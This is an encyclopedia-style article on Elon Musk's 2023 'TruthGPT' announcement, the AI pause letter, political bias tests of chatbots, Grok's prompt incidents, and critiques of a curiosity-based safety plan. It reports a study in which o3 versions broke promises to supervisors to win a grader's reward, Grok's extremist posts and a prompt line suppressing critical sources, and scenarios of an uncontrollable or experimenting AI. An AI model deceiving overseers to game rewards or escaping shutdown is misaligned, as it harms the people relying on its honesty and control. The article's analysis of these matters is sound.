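# Elon Musk's "TruthGPT" announcement on Fox News, April 2023

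## The Fox News interview, the pause letter and the press

In April 2023, Elon Musk said on Fox News that he would start an AI called TruthGPT as an alternative to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released the previous November. He accused OpenAI of training its AI to lie. He also presented the project as a safety measure, arguing that an AI curious about the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humanity. xAI, the company Musk had incorporated a month before the interview, released its chatbot in November 2023 under the name Grok instead.

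At the time, Musk ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and he had bought Twitter in 2022. He had also helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit laboratory in 2015 and left its board in early 2018. His interviewer, Tucker Carlson, was a conservative commentator who hosted *Tucker Carlson Tonight*. According to a Fox News press release (2023), the programme averaged 3.3 million viewers in March 2023, the largest audience in cable news.

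ChatGPT answers typed questions in fluent prose. It runs on a large language model, a program that learns the patterns of a huge body of text and is then trained further, or fine-tuned, to shape how it answers. OpenAI names its models GPT, for "generative pre-trained transformer", and Musk borrowed the letters. Musk at first praised ChatGPT in public. Within days of its release he told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that it was "scary good", according to the Associated Press (AP) report that ran in Fortune as *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023). He later began posting examples of what he saw as its left-wing bias. On 17 February 2023, two months before he used the name on television, he tweeted "What we need is TruthGPT". gHacks' *Elon Musk's latest project* quotes the tweet.

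### The broadcast

Carlson and Musk recorded the interview on 13 April. Fox announced it the next day as a two-night event on AI, Twitter, Tesla and SpaceX's latest launch, released a teaser on Sunday 16 April, and aired the two parts at 8 p.m. Eastern time on 17 and 18 April. The programme ended when Fox dismissed Carlson on Monday 24 April, as Bauder (2023) reported in *Tucker Carlson finally breaks his silence after being fired by Fox*.

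Musk made the announcement in part one of the interview, and Fox News published the central passage before the programme aired. He said he was going to "start something which I call TruthGPT", and described it as a "maximum truth-seeking AI" whose aim would be to understand how the universe works. He thought this "might be the best path to safety", since an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be "unlikely to annihilate humans because we are an interesting part of the universe".

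"Truth-seeking" can mean two things, and Musk seems to have wanted both. In the context of his complaint about ChatGPT, it means that an AI says only what is true. In his sentence about the universe, it means that the AI's own goal is to find out what is true. A machine could have either property without the other. An error-free encyclopedia has no goal of discovering anything, and a system built to pursue discovery might deceive people if that helped it reach its goal.

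In the interview, as Fox and the wire services reported it, Musk described no product and gave no release date. He did not explain how anyone would train an AI to seek truth, or how an outsider could tell whether the training had worked. He also did not name his new company, which the AP found in Nevada's business register.

He said more about the danger. He told Carlson that chimpanzees are stronger and more agile than people, but people come out ahead because they are smarter. The Observer-Reporter quotes him then asking what would happen when a machine arrived that was "vastly smarter than the smartest person". He called AI more dangerous than "mismanaged aircraft design or production maintenance or bad car production" because it carried a risk of "civilizational destruction". He said the probability was not trivial, however small one might think it. When Carlson asked whether an AI could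 take control and reach a point where nobody could turn it off, Musk answered "Yeah, absolutely". The Daily BS (2023) led with that exchange.

He therefore argued for regulation, calling himself a "big fan" of it. He said that waiting to regulate AI until after something bad had happened could be catastrophic. The Daily Wire's *Elon Musk Warns Of Grave Danger That AI Could Pose To Humanity* put this point near the top. In a tweet that weekend, Musk wrote that he had already urged AI regulation in his only one-on-one meeting with Barack Obama as president, rather than promoting Tesla or SpaceX.

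*Elon Musk warns of AI's impact on elections, calls for US oversight* (Halon, 2023) gives the fullest account of part two of the interview, which turned to elections and emergency powers. Musk expected people to use AI as a tool in elections, and wondered whether, with a smart enough AI, "are they using the tool or is the tool using them?" Some commentators had talked of blowing up server farms as a last resort. Musk preferred a contingency plan under which the government could shut off their electricity, saying "you don't have to blow it up, you can just cut the power". If the administrators' passwords had stopped working and software commands could no longer halt the system, he said, "we probably want to have some kind of hardware off switch". He admitted that he had no precise answer, but this was the most concrete proposal he made about AI on either night, though it was unrelated to TruthGPT.

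Carlson put more emphasis on propaganda. Promoting the interview on *Fox & Friends* that Monday morning, he compared AI to nuclear weapons, but said the "deeper problem" was that the software would "control our understanding of reality" and do so dishonestly, for political effect. This worry is separate from Musk's worry about extinction, because a politically slanted chatbot need not threaten anyone's life and an AI that escaped human control might have no politics. TruthGPT was supposed to address both, which probably helped it as an announcement but has made it harder to assess since.

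### The pause letter and the founding of xAI

Less than four weeks before the broadcast, Musk had signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The letter called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, released about a week earlier. It said the pause should be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly. In the meantime, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside auditors to enforce. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic material and legal liability for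 harm. It explicitly did not call for a pause on AI development in general.

More than 1,000 people had signed the pause letter when Inquirer's *Elon Musk Open Letter Urges Pause On AI* covered it. Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were the best-known signatories. The count later passed 31,000.

The interview changes how two passages of the letter read. The letter asks whether we should let machines flood our information channels "with propaganda and untruth", which is close to what Musk told Carlson about ChatGPT. It also says that decisions about building minds that might replace us "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Musk was one of those leaders and already had a company, X.AI Corp. According to the AP, Nevada's secretary of state lists it as formed on 9 March 2023, with Musk as director and his longtime adviser Jared Birchall as secretary. The Inquirer's article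 on the letter ended by mentioning rumours from February that Musk was trying to build a competitor to ChatGPT. According to The Daily BS, the *Financial Times* had reported his plans for a new firm by the day of the broadcast, and he confirmed the intention that evening.

The tweet came in February, the company on 9 March, the letter on 22 March and the television announcement on 17 April. Fortune used its headline on the AP's report to accuse Musk of inconsistency, saying he was launching a rival "just weeks after calling for A.I. development to be stalled". The AP's text does not mention the letter.

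Two years later, OpenAI made the stronger charge that Musk had acted in bad faith. He had sued the company over its move away from a purely nonprofit structure, and it responded with counterclaims (OpenAI, 2025). Its lawyers alleged that Musk "noisily supported" the moratorium days after "the clandestine incorporation of his nascent competitor", and that the moratorium would have stalled OpenAI while everyone else, "most notably Musk", caught up. They also alleged that he was recruiting researchers with the promise of a rival to OpenAI in the months before he presented xAI to the public on 12 July 2023.

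This claim is partly right. The letter asked for a pause only on systems more powerful than GPT-4, so a laboratory with no model could hire, buy chips and train for a long while before reaching that limit. A pause would have delayed OpenAI's next model and had little effect on xAI. But "most notably Musk" is an overstatement, because xAI was two weeks old and, of all the organisations that stood to catch up, the least able to do so in six months. Google was far better placed, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, still would not commit to the pause.

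The simple charge of inconsistency is weaker still, because the letter Musk signed proposed that everybody stop together, and a person can want that without being obliged to stop alone. In a podcast interview that Fortune (2023) reported on 31 March, Pichai was asked why he could not simply email his engineers and tell them to pause. He replied, "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, told The Guardian six months after the letter that many corporate leaders had privately wanted a pause but felt trapped in a race, and that "no company can pause alone". No pause was in effect by mid-April 2023, and the letter had not asked anyone to refrain from founding a company or training a model weaker than GPT-4.

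These replies do not answer a narrower complaint, that Musk signed as a worried citizen without disclosing his stake in the outcome. His later explanations address it only indirectly. At the VivaTech conference in France in June 2023, he said "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" and that he had wanted to state his view for the record (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*). Taken at face value, this counts against OpenAI's theory, since nobody would plan to stall a rival with a letter he expected to fail. It also means that he risked little by signing. Tegmark had not expected the letter to stop the companies either, so Musk's low expectations alone do not show that he was insincere.

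In a deposition released in February 2026, Musk said he had signed the pause letter because "it seemed like a good idea", and denied that he had done so because of his new company. He wanted "to urge caution with AI development", according to TechCrunch's article *Musk bashes OpenAI in deposition, saying ‘nobody committed suicide because of Grok’*.

On 30 April 2026, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit in Oakland, California, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt asked Musk why he had not disclosed xAI when he signed the pause letter. Musk answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" that hundreds of other people had signed too. TechYes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* reproduces the exchange, and The Verge's *An “ongoing conversation” around open source* is an entry from that outlet's live courtroom coverage. Musk's answer was true but did not explain why he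 had not disclosed xAI. A letter with no legal force works only through the standing of its signatories, so readers had good reason to care what interests the most famous of them held.

Musk signed the pause letter after xAI was incorporated, not "shortly before", as the Verge's entry says. Nevada records date the incorporation to 9 March, and the letter is dated 22 March. He could not have signed an early copy before the company existed, because the text uses GPT-4 as its threshold and cites the technical report that OpenAI published with that model in the middle of the month. OpenAI's 2025 filing, which has Savitt's name on it, gives the same order. Musk had therefore taken the first step towards competing before he called for a pause, whereas the Verge's order implies that he decided to compete after the call failed.

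OpenAI's account is also flawed. The filing says that Musk did not publicly announce his plan to compete when he incorporated xAI, and that he did so "only months later", in July. But he said on Fox News on 17 April that he would build an alternative to ChatGPT, and the AP had published the Nevada record by the next morning. The plan was therefore secret for less than six weeks, though that period included the day the letter came out, which is the date that matters for the complaint about disclosure.

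Savitt also pressed Musk on his motives during the rest of the cross-examination. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk, asked what he knew of OpenAI's safety protocols, answered that the company could not be safe because it sought a profit. Fortune (2026) reports that the next day Savitt had him confirm that Tesla, SpaceX, Neuralink and X were all for-profit companies. Musk had also incorporated xAI as a for-profit public benefit corporation, a company that commits itself to a social purpose alongside its shareholders' interests, so it would fail the standard he applied to OpenAI. The jury later sided with Altman, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported, but the case was about OpenAI's obligations as a nonprofit, and the verdict did not settle why Musk signed the letter.

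### How the press took it

The wire services treated the announcement as business news. Reuters, in a report Inquirer ran as *Elon Musk says he will start 'TruthGPT' AI* (2023), called it "an apparent challenge to ChatGPT" and mostly left Musk's statements unchallenged. The AP dug further, reporting the Nevada record, his history with OpenAI, and American safety regulators' investigation of crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance software, which bears on how far to trust him to build safe AI. It also changed Musk's argument slightly, making it easier to believe. In the AP's paraphrase, an AI that wants to understand *humanity* is less likely to destroy it, whereas Musk had spoken of an AI that wants to understand the universe and finds humanity interesting as a part of it.

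Conservative outlets covered the interview favorably but emphasized different parts of it. Fox's own article presented Musk's accusation almost as fact, reporting that left-wing experts train chatbots to lie, "Musk explained". NTD's *Musk Warns AI Could Destroy Civilization, Says Google Co-Founder Seeks ‘Digital God’* presented the plan as a "pro-human" option. The Daily Wire led with extinction and the need for regulation, which was not an obvious theme for a conservative site. UnHerd (2023) opened with Musk's criticism of Mark Zuckerberg's election spending and with free speech at Twitter. The first critical coverage also concerned Twitter. The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk Tosses Out Wild, Unsubstantiated Claim During Tucker Carlson Interview* (2023), based on Sunday's teaser, criticized his statement that government agencies had "full access" to the platform, including private messages.

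A fair amount of the coverage on both sides got basic facts wrong. The Daily BS called Google co-founder Larry Page a co-founder of OpenAI too, though Musk had said on the programme that he started OpenAI because Page alarmed him. Carlson told *Fox & Friends* that Microsoft and Google owned ChatGPT. TheWrap, in a mocking report about Musk saving the world from "political correctness", said he boasted of inventing the name ChatGPT; the AP, more plausibly, took the boast to be about the name OpenAI.

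Technology sites were less enthusiastic. Futurism found the interview "bombastic" and was more interested in what Musk said about Page, which it conceded was not "entirely implausible". Gizmodo reported that Musk had "lambasted" OpenAI and wanted a third option beside it and Google, and described the evidence behind his accusation as anecdotal. The Washington Times (2023), a conservative paper sympathetic to the complaint, listed some anecdotes that readers had been passing around. In these, ChatGPT declined to argue one side of disputes over climate change or gender identity and, in a case that went viral, declined to use a racial slur even to save the world from nuclear devastation. These examples show the chatbot refusing to say things rather than making false statements.

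## The charge that OpenAI was training its AI to lie

Halon quotes Musk as telling Carlson, "What's happening is they're training the AI to lie". According to NTD, Musk argued that OpenAI was making ChatGPT politically correct, and that this was "simply another way of being untruthful, saying untruthful things".

Musk had made this accusation four months before the Fox News announcement. In December 2022, Altman complained on Twitter that users were coaxing racist and sexist answers out of OpenAI's tools and then taking offence at them. Musk, who opposed filters on the chatbot's answers, replied on 16 December: "The danger of training AI to be woke – in other words, lie – is deadly". *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls Elon Musk a ‘jerk’* (Prakash, 2023) reproduces the tweet.

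The phrase "in other words" combines three different complaints: a chatbot may refuse a request, lean towards one political side in the answers it does give, or state as fact something its makers know to be false. Only the third is a lie in the ordinary sense, since the first two don't require an intent to deceive.

In February 2023, ChatGPT refused to write a poem praising Donald Trump, explaining that it could only "provide neutral and informative answers", but it wrote one praising Joe Biden (Fortune, 2023). The refusal asserted nothing false about Trump, though treating the two men differently showed slant. The explanation was untrue, since ChatGPT could plainly write such a poem. This is about as close as the well-known examples came to a falsehood, and it would be a lie only if someone at OpenAI had wanted users to believe it. Musk did not distinguish between refusals, slant, falsehoods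 and lies. According to The Daily Beast's *Why ‘Woke’ Chatbots Are the New Culture War Battlefields*, he described ChatGPT's refusal to argue for fossil fuels as training an AI to lie.

### How human preferences shape a chatbot

OpenAI first trained ChatGPT's model to predict the next word in internet text, a stage called pre-training. The model learned grammar and facts from that text, but also picked up its biases. Fine-tuning then used human reviewers' judgments to turn the text predictor into an assistant.

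The reviewers mostly compare. A reviewer reads a prompt and two possible answers, A and B, and picks the better one. From many thousands of these choices, engineers train a second program, the reward model, which reads an answer and gives it a single score, r. They adjust the reward model until its scores predict the reviewers' choices according to this formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

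Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that reviewers will choose A about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 11.2 and 10.2 would also give 73%. In the last step, the chatbot answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a training algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely.

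The formula has no term for truth. The score estimates what reviewers will choose, so accuracy counts only as far as they notice and care about it. A reviewer who cannot check a claim may well prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. Musk could reasonably have worried that this kind of training rewards what pleases people, but that problem applies to any subject and has no particular connection with being "woke".

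The chatbot learns to refuse requests because of the instructions its reviewers follow. OpenAI gave "do not complete requests for illegal content" and "avoid taking a position on controversial topics" as examples of its guidance at the time. Reviewers who follow such rules will prefer a polite refusal to a compliant answer in the cases they see. The chatbot then generalizes to prompts that no reviewer saw, and may refuse a harmless request because it resembles a forbidden one.

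Slant can enter through the reviewers' own opinions. If 60 reviewers in 100 prefer the more left-leaning of two answers, the formula puts the scores about 0.41 apart. A chatbot trained only to maximize its score would then give the left-leaning answer every time. Developers usually penalize the chatbot for drifting too far from its pre-trained version, which softens the effect. A modest majority among reviewers can still make the chatbot's answers consistently slanted, without anyone having endorsed a statement they believed to be false.

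OpenAI gave much the same account in *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?*, published on 16 February 2023, the day before Musk tweeted that the world needed TruthGPT. The company accepted that many complaints about biased answers were valid, and said that ChatGPT sometimes refused requests it should have answered and also made things up. But it said its guidelines told reviewers not to favor any political group, and it called biases that emerged anyway "bugs, not features". It released part of those guidelines, said it was working to share aggregate demographic information about its reviewers, and promised to let users customize the chatbot's behavior. "We made a mistake," OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said more bluntly in an interview quoted in Benzinga's *Musk Criticizes ChatGPT For Being 'Woke'*.

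OpenAI had an obvious interest in calling the bias accidental, and it published only a portion of the guidelines, so readers could not check the rest. But an accusation of lying needs some evidence that the company rewarded answers it knew to be false, and the published accounts of the interview include none from Musk.

### Measuring the slant

There was better evidence for Musk's claim of a political lean. Early in 2023 David Rozado gave ChatGPT standard political orientation tests and found its answers left of centre. Jochen Hartmann and two colleagues used statements from voting advice applications, the online quizzes that match voters with parties, and found a pro-environmental, left-libertarian lean. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) cites their finding among several similar results. Such quizzes are crude, because rewording a question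 can change a model's answer, but other methods also found a left lean.

A left-leaning model has not necessarily been trained away from the truth, though Musk's argument assumes that it has. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) came close to testing this assumption in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They trained reward models of three sizes on four datasets of true and false answers, covering everyday facts, school science, facts from Wikipedia, and questions that language models often get wrong. They removed the little political content they could find, then had each model score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, with each pair on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and the gap usually grew with model size. Three existing reward models,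 trained on ordinary human preferences, also leaned left.

The experiment does not show that left-wing opinions are truer. The lean was strong on labor unions but reversed on the death penalty and taxes, which are largely matters of value. An OpenAI model, GPT-3.5, had written the political statements and may have introduced its own biases. Fulay and colleagues tested only reward models, not finished chatbots, and warned that the reward models might have learned quirks of the datasets instead of truth. They checked whether simple word patterns could explain the lean and found that they probably did for one dataset but not for the other three, which leaves the cause open. The experiment does undermine the inference that a slanted model is dishonest, because a slant appeared in models that researchers had trained to favor true statements.

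The models of 2023 are obsolete, and the companies now run their own tests. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test in which OpenAI asked its own models, but no competitor's, about 500 questions covering 100 topics from five political angles. One of those models, GPT-5 thinking, graded the answers from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). The worst of the older models scored 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Emotionally charged liberal prompts biased the answers more than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the figure is less reassuring than it sounds.

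Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested six models on 1,350 pairs of requests, such as requests for persuasive essays on opposing sides of the same dispute. Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether each side got equally good help. Here too, a company was evaluating its own product, though Anthropic published the questions and grading instructions, and GPT-5 gave broadly similar grades when Anthropic used it as a check. Grok 4 and one other rival model scored slightly higher than Claude.

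The Washington Post published the best-known independent comparison in June 2026. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) describes asking models more than two dozen political questions, limiting each answer to 30 words, and sorting the answers by hand by whether they gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both.

| Company | Even-handed help, November 2025 (Anthropic) | Left-leaning arguments only, June 2026 (The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*) |
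|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 80% (GPT-5.5) |
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Anthropic | 95% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 43% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 40% (Grok 4.3) |

The columns measure different things, so they do not contradict each other. A model can write equally good essays for both sides on request and still pick a side when asked the question directly. Anthropic objected that the Post's test did not reflect normal use, and the 30-word limit does leave little room for a second opinion. But Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers under the same limit, so the limit cannot be the whole explanation. OpenAI told the Post that it could not replicate the findings.

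Just before the 2026 midterm elections, the research studio Convovo asked models to name one candidate in each of 479 races and not to hedge. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that when they chose between the two main parties, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat 1,082 times out of 1,111, and Grok 4.7 picked the Republican 952 times out of 1,038. Both still refused more than a fifth of the time. Convovo ran the test through the companies' developer interfaces, and the consumer apps declined to answer the same question.

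People using the app get much milder answers. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans asked election questions from their own ChatGPT accounts in the last days of the campaign. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. When ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations was on, its answers moved slightly towards the user's own party, by a tenth of a standard deviation. This preliminary result suggests flattery of the user more than a consistent bias towards one party.

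So the political lean Musk complained of was real, and it has lasted, at least in OpenAI's models when they are questioned directly. None of these tests measured whether the answers were false, or whether anyone at the company knew they were.

### Grok by the same standard

Musk's chatbot, Grok, has had a more erratic record. *AI's Political Architecture* recounts a study in which Andrew Hall of Stanford and two colleagues had Americans rate the answers of the main models released by late summer 2025. The raters judged Grok the most left-wing. In the Post's test the following June, Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model but still gave purely left-leaning ones more often. By October it was choosing Republicans in nine races out of ten. The tests differ too much to show a trend, and *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) describes the evidence on Grok as mixed. But researchers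 at Brookings, who gave political quizzes to seven chatbots, singled out Grok as the one that had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted.

Grok differs clearly from other models on certain subjects. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, had six models write texts on 107 Swedish policy proposals and scored each model's stance from −2 (against) to +2 (for). On whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, Grok 4.3 scored +1.22, while the other five averaged −0.03. On introducing a third legal gender, Grok scored −0.46 and the others averaged +0.83. Across all the issues, Grok was no closer to the main conservative party than to the Social Democrats, so what sets it apart is its stance on migration, crime and gender, where Musk is also most outspoken. Another model scored the texts, and human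 coders have not yet finished checking the scores.

Versions of Grok also differ sharply from one another. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, compared how models treat matched left-wing and right-wing topics. Grok 4.1 Fast had the best average of the commercial models, 67.5%, and Grok 4.3 had the worst, 48.4%. (Dan Hendrycks, a co-author, has advised xAI on safety.) They also reran Anthropic's public set of paired requests, on which Grok 4 had scored 96%, and Grok 4.3 scored 53%. They used a different grader, but that probably does not explain the drop, because OpenAI's newer model scored 90%, almost the same as its predecessor. Anthropic had run Grok 4 with xAI's standard instructions, which may account for some of the drop.

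The model receives those instructions, called the system prompt, before every conversation. A company can rewrite them in minutes without retraining the model, and xAI's changes are the best evidence about intent at either company. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. xAI removed the line and blamed an employee who it said had acted without approval. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI again blamed an unauthorized change, and started publishing its prompts.

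The next change followed a complaint from Musk. In June 2025 a user asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, and Grok answered that right-wing violence had been "more frequent and deadly", as ZME Science reported. Counts of politically motivated killings over those years broadly support the claim about deaths. Musk called the answer objectively false and accused Grok of parroting the legacy media. By early July its prompt included an instruction to assume that some information from the media is biased, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), and Grok had told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental".

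On 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and four days later apologized for "horrific behavior". It said that an update to the code around the model, live for about 16 hours, had brought back old instructions that made Grok echo the extremist posts it was replying to. One of them told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Musk said Grok had been too eager to please. xAI's account of the mechanism is plausible, and its defence is essentially the one OpenAI made in February 2023, that the company did not intend the result. But xAI had written the instructions. Two days before the Hitler posts, TechCrunch's *‘Improved’ Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood’s ‘Jewish executives’* had also quoted Grok's claim that Jewish executives "still dominate leadership" at the major film studios, so the problem was not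 confined to those 16 hours.

The New York Times documented a more deliberate correction that same week. Asked about the biggest threat to Western civilization, Grok named misinformation and disinformation. Musk apologized for the "idiotic" answer and promised to fix it, and the next day Grok named low birth rates, one of his longstanding concerns. The question has no factual answer, so neither response was a lie. But Musk had publicly done what he accused OpenAI of doing, which was bending an AI's answers to suit its makers' politics.

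xAI's case for Grok is that it gives straight answers where its competitors hedge. In March 2026 Musk and the company promoted Grok 4.20 as the only "non-woke" chatbot, one that "doesn't equivocate", according to Miller (2026), in *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*. Some evidence supports them: Anthropic's test recorded almost no refusals from Grok 4, so on that part of Musk's original complaint his company did better. Yet bluntness is not accuracy, and a confident answer can be wrong. xAI, which has belonged to SpaceX since February 2026 and now goes by SpaceXAI, did not respond to the Post's questions, or in time to TechCrunch's about the Convovo test.

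The company similarly offers Grokipedia, its AI-written encyclopedia, as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared the two encyclopedias' biographies of 1,614 American politicians. For nine in ten Republicans, but only about half of Democrats, Grokipedia's version read as though a more conservative author had written it. They concluded that Grokipedia exaggerates differences, moving the most liberal politicians further left and the most conservative further right, rather than simply favoring one party.

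No evidence has emerged that either company trained its model to assert known falsehoods. The closest case is the order from inside xAI to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump, which kept the model from reporting what those sources said.

### "Truth-seeking" as a federal purchasing rule

Musk's phrase "truth-seeking" entered US government policy on 23 July 2025, two weeks after the "MechaHitler" posts, when President Trump signed an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty when evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool, and developers may not deliberately build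 partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order uses "truth-seeking" only to mean saying what is true and does not address an AI's own curiosity.

The order lists truth and neutrality separately, which avoids the confusion in Musk's tweet. It also assumes that a developer can achieve both, which the results of Fulay and colleagues put in some doubt. Officials can still confuse the two. That same month, according to The New Republic, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, sent formal demands to four technology companies, including OpenAI, after their chatbots ranked Trump below other recent presidents for his record on antisemitism. Such a ranking is a judgment, so a purchasing officer could not check it against a correct answer.

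In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to write the principles into contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Vendors can meet the neutrality requirement largely by disclosing documents such as system prompts and evaluations. The order was still in effect when The New Republic described it in July 2026. In the Post's test in June 2026, the model behind ChatGPT still gave only left-leaning arguments in four out of five answers.

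## The argument that a truth-seeking AI would spare humanity

The federal rule concerns what an AI says. Musk's safety argument needs "truth-seeking" in its other sense, an AI whose own goal is to find things out. Such an AI, he said on Fox News, "might be the best path to safety". In steps, his argument goes:

1. The AI's goal is to understand the universe.
2. Humans are an interesting part of the universe.
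3. An AI preserves what interests it.
4. So the AI is unlikely to annihilate humans.

Musk didn't state step 3, and the conclusion doesn't follow without it. Instead, NTD reported, he offered a comparison with humans, who could exterminate the chimpanzees but have chosen not to. He also hedged with "might" and "unlikely", so a critic can't refute him just by describing one curious AI that kills everybody. His argument only requires that curiosity give humanity better odds of survival than the other available goals.

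Chimpanzees are an awkward example for this argument, and Musk used them in the same interview to show why the smarter species comes out ahead. They survive, but they are endangered, mostly because people clear their forests, hunt them and infect them with diseases. None of this required anyone to want them gone. People have also kept them in zoos and experimented on them in laboratories. A weaker species can therefore survive the arrival of a stronger one, but under whatever conditions the stronger one allows.

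### Training an AI to be curious

Step 1 works only if a developer can choose an AI's goals. But training rewards only a model's behavior, and many different goals can lead to behavior that earns the same rewards.

The blogger Scott Alexander applied this to curiosity five days after xAI's launch, in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). In his example, xAI rewards an AI whenever it acts curious, and the AI uncovers Mayan cities and sends probes to Neptune's moons. It may have learned to seek complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest to achieve if the solar system were empty. Or it may have learned to seek complexity by some formal measure, and random noise can score higher than people on such a measure. By Claude Shannon's standard measure of information, a letter picked at random from the alphabet carries about 4.7 bits, while a letter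 of English prose carries roughly one because readers can mostly guess it from what came before. An AI that maximized this measure would therefore prefer random letters to English prose.

*Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that human curiosity is selective. A child who loves dinosaurs may be bored by history homework, and most people care more about gossip than about the valence electrons of carbon. To share our sense of what is interesting, an AI would need much the same detailed picture of human preferences as it would need to have good values, so aiming for curiosity saves little work.

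A model can also learn to pursue whatever it believes its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

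A late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned from the documents that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 points to 78 during training, so the later model's honesty depended much more on what it had learned the grader rewarded.

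The models were unfinished, the upward trend appeared only on some tasks, and the experiment did not involve Grok. The results still weaken the case for step 1. A model that pursues truth and a model that pursues its grader's approval behave identically as long as the grader rewards truth, so xAI could reward truth-seeking for years without learning which one it had made.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised a version of this problem with Musk in February 2026. He suggested that an AI designing rocket engines too complex for people to check might earn its rewards by lying about them. Musk replied that "reality is the best verifier," since a badly designed rocket blows up. Patel pointed out that an AI could get the physics right and still deceive the people it worked for. Musk answered that it must at least know what is physically real.

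That is true, but it makes accurate beliefs a means to an end, and they are useful for almost any end. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a mind can understand the universe very well and want nearly anything. Patel gave the example of physicists who did excellent science under the Nazis and the Soviets. Musk said that people stuck in such a system need not believe in it. That may be fair to the physicists, but it implies that their devotion to truth in physics did not determine whom their work served.

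Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, criticized Musk's plan in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In its online supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they restate their objections, including that nobody knows how to engineer exact desires into an AI, and present Grok's "MechaHitler" posts as confirmation of this. The posts are weaker evidence than that, because xAI traced them to Grok's written instructions, not to a goal it had acquired in training. But Yudkowsky and Soares also note Musk's complaint that rewriting the instructions had not worked because the problem was in the underlying model.

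### What a curious AI would do with people

Alexander disputes step 3 even if xAI solves the training problem. He points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, which "rarely ends well for the fruit flies". A curious AI might make half of humanity flourish and keep the other half miserable as a control group. It might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles, then run simulations instead. Even if it began by giving everyone a good life, it would eventually learn what happens when people live well. Alexander mentions scientists who built colonies of contented rats, saw the result and went back to testing how long rats swim before they drown.

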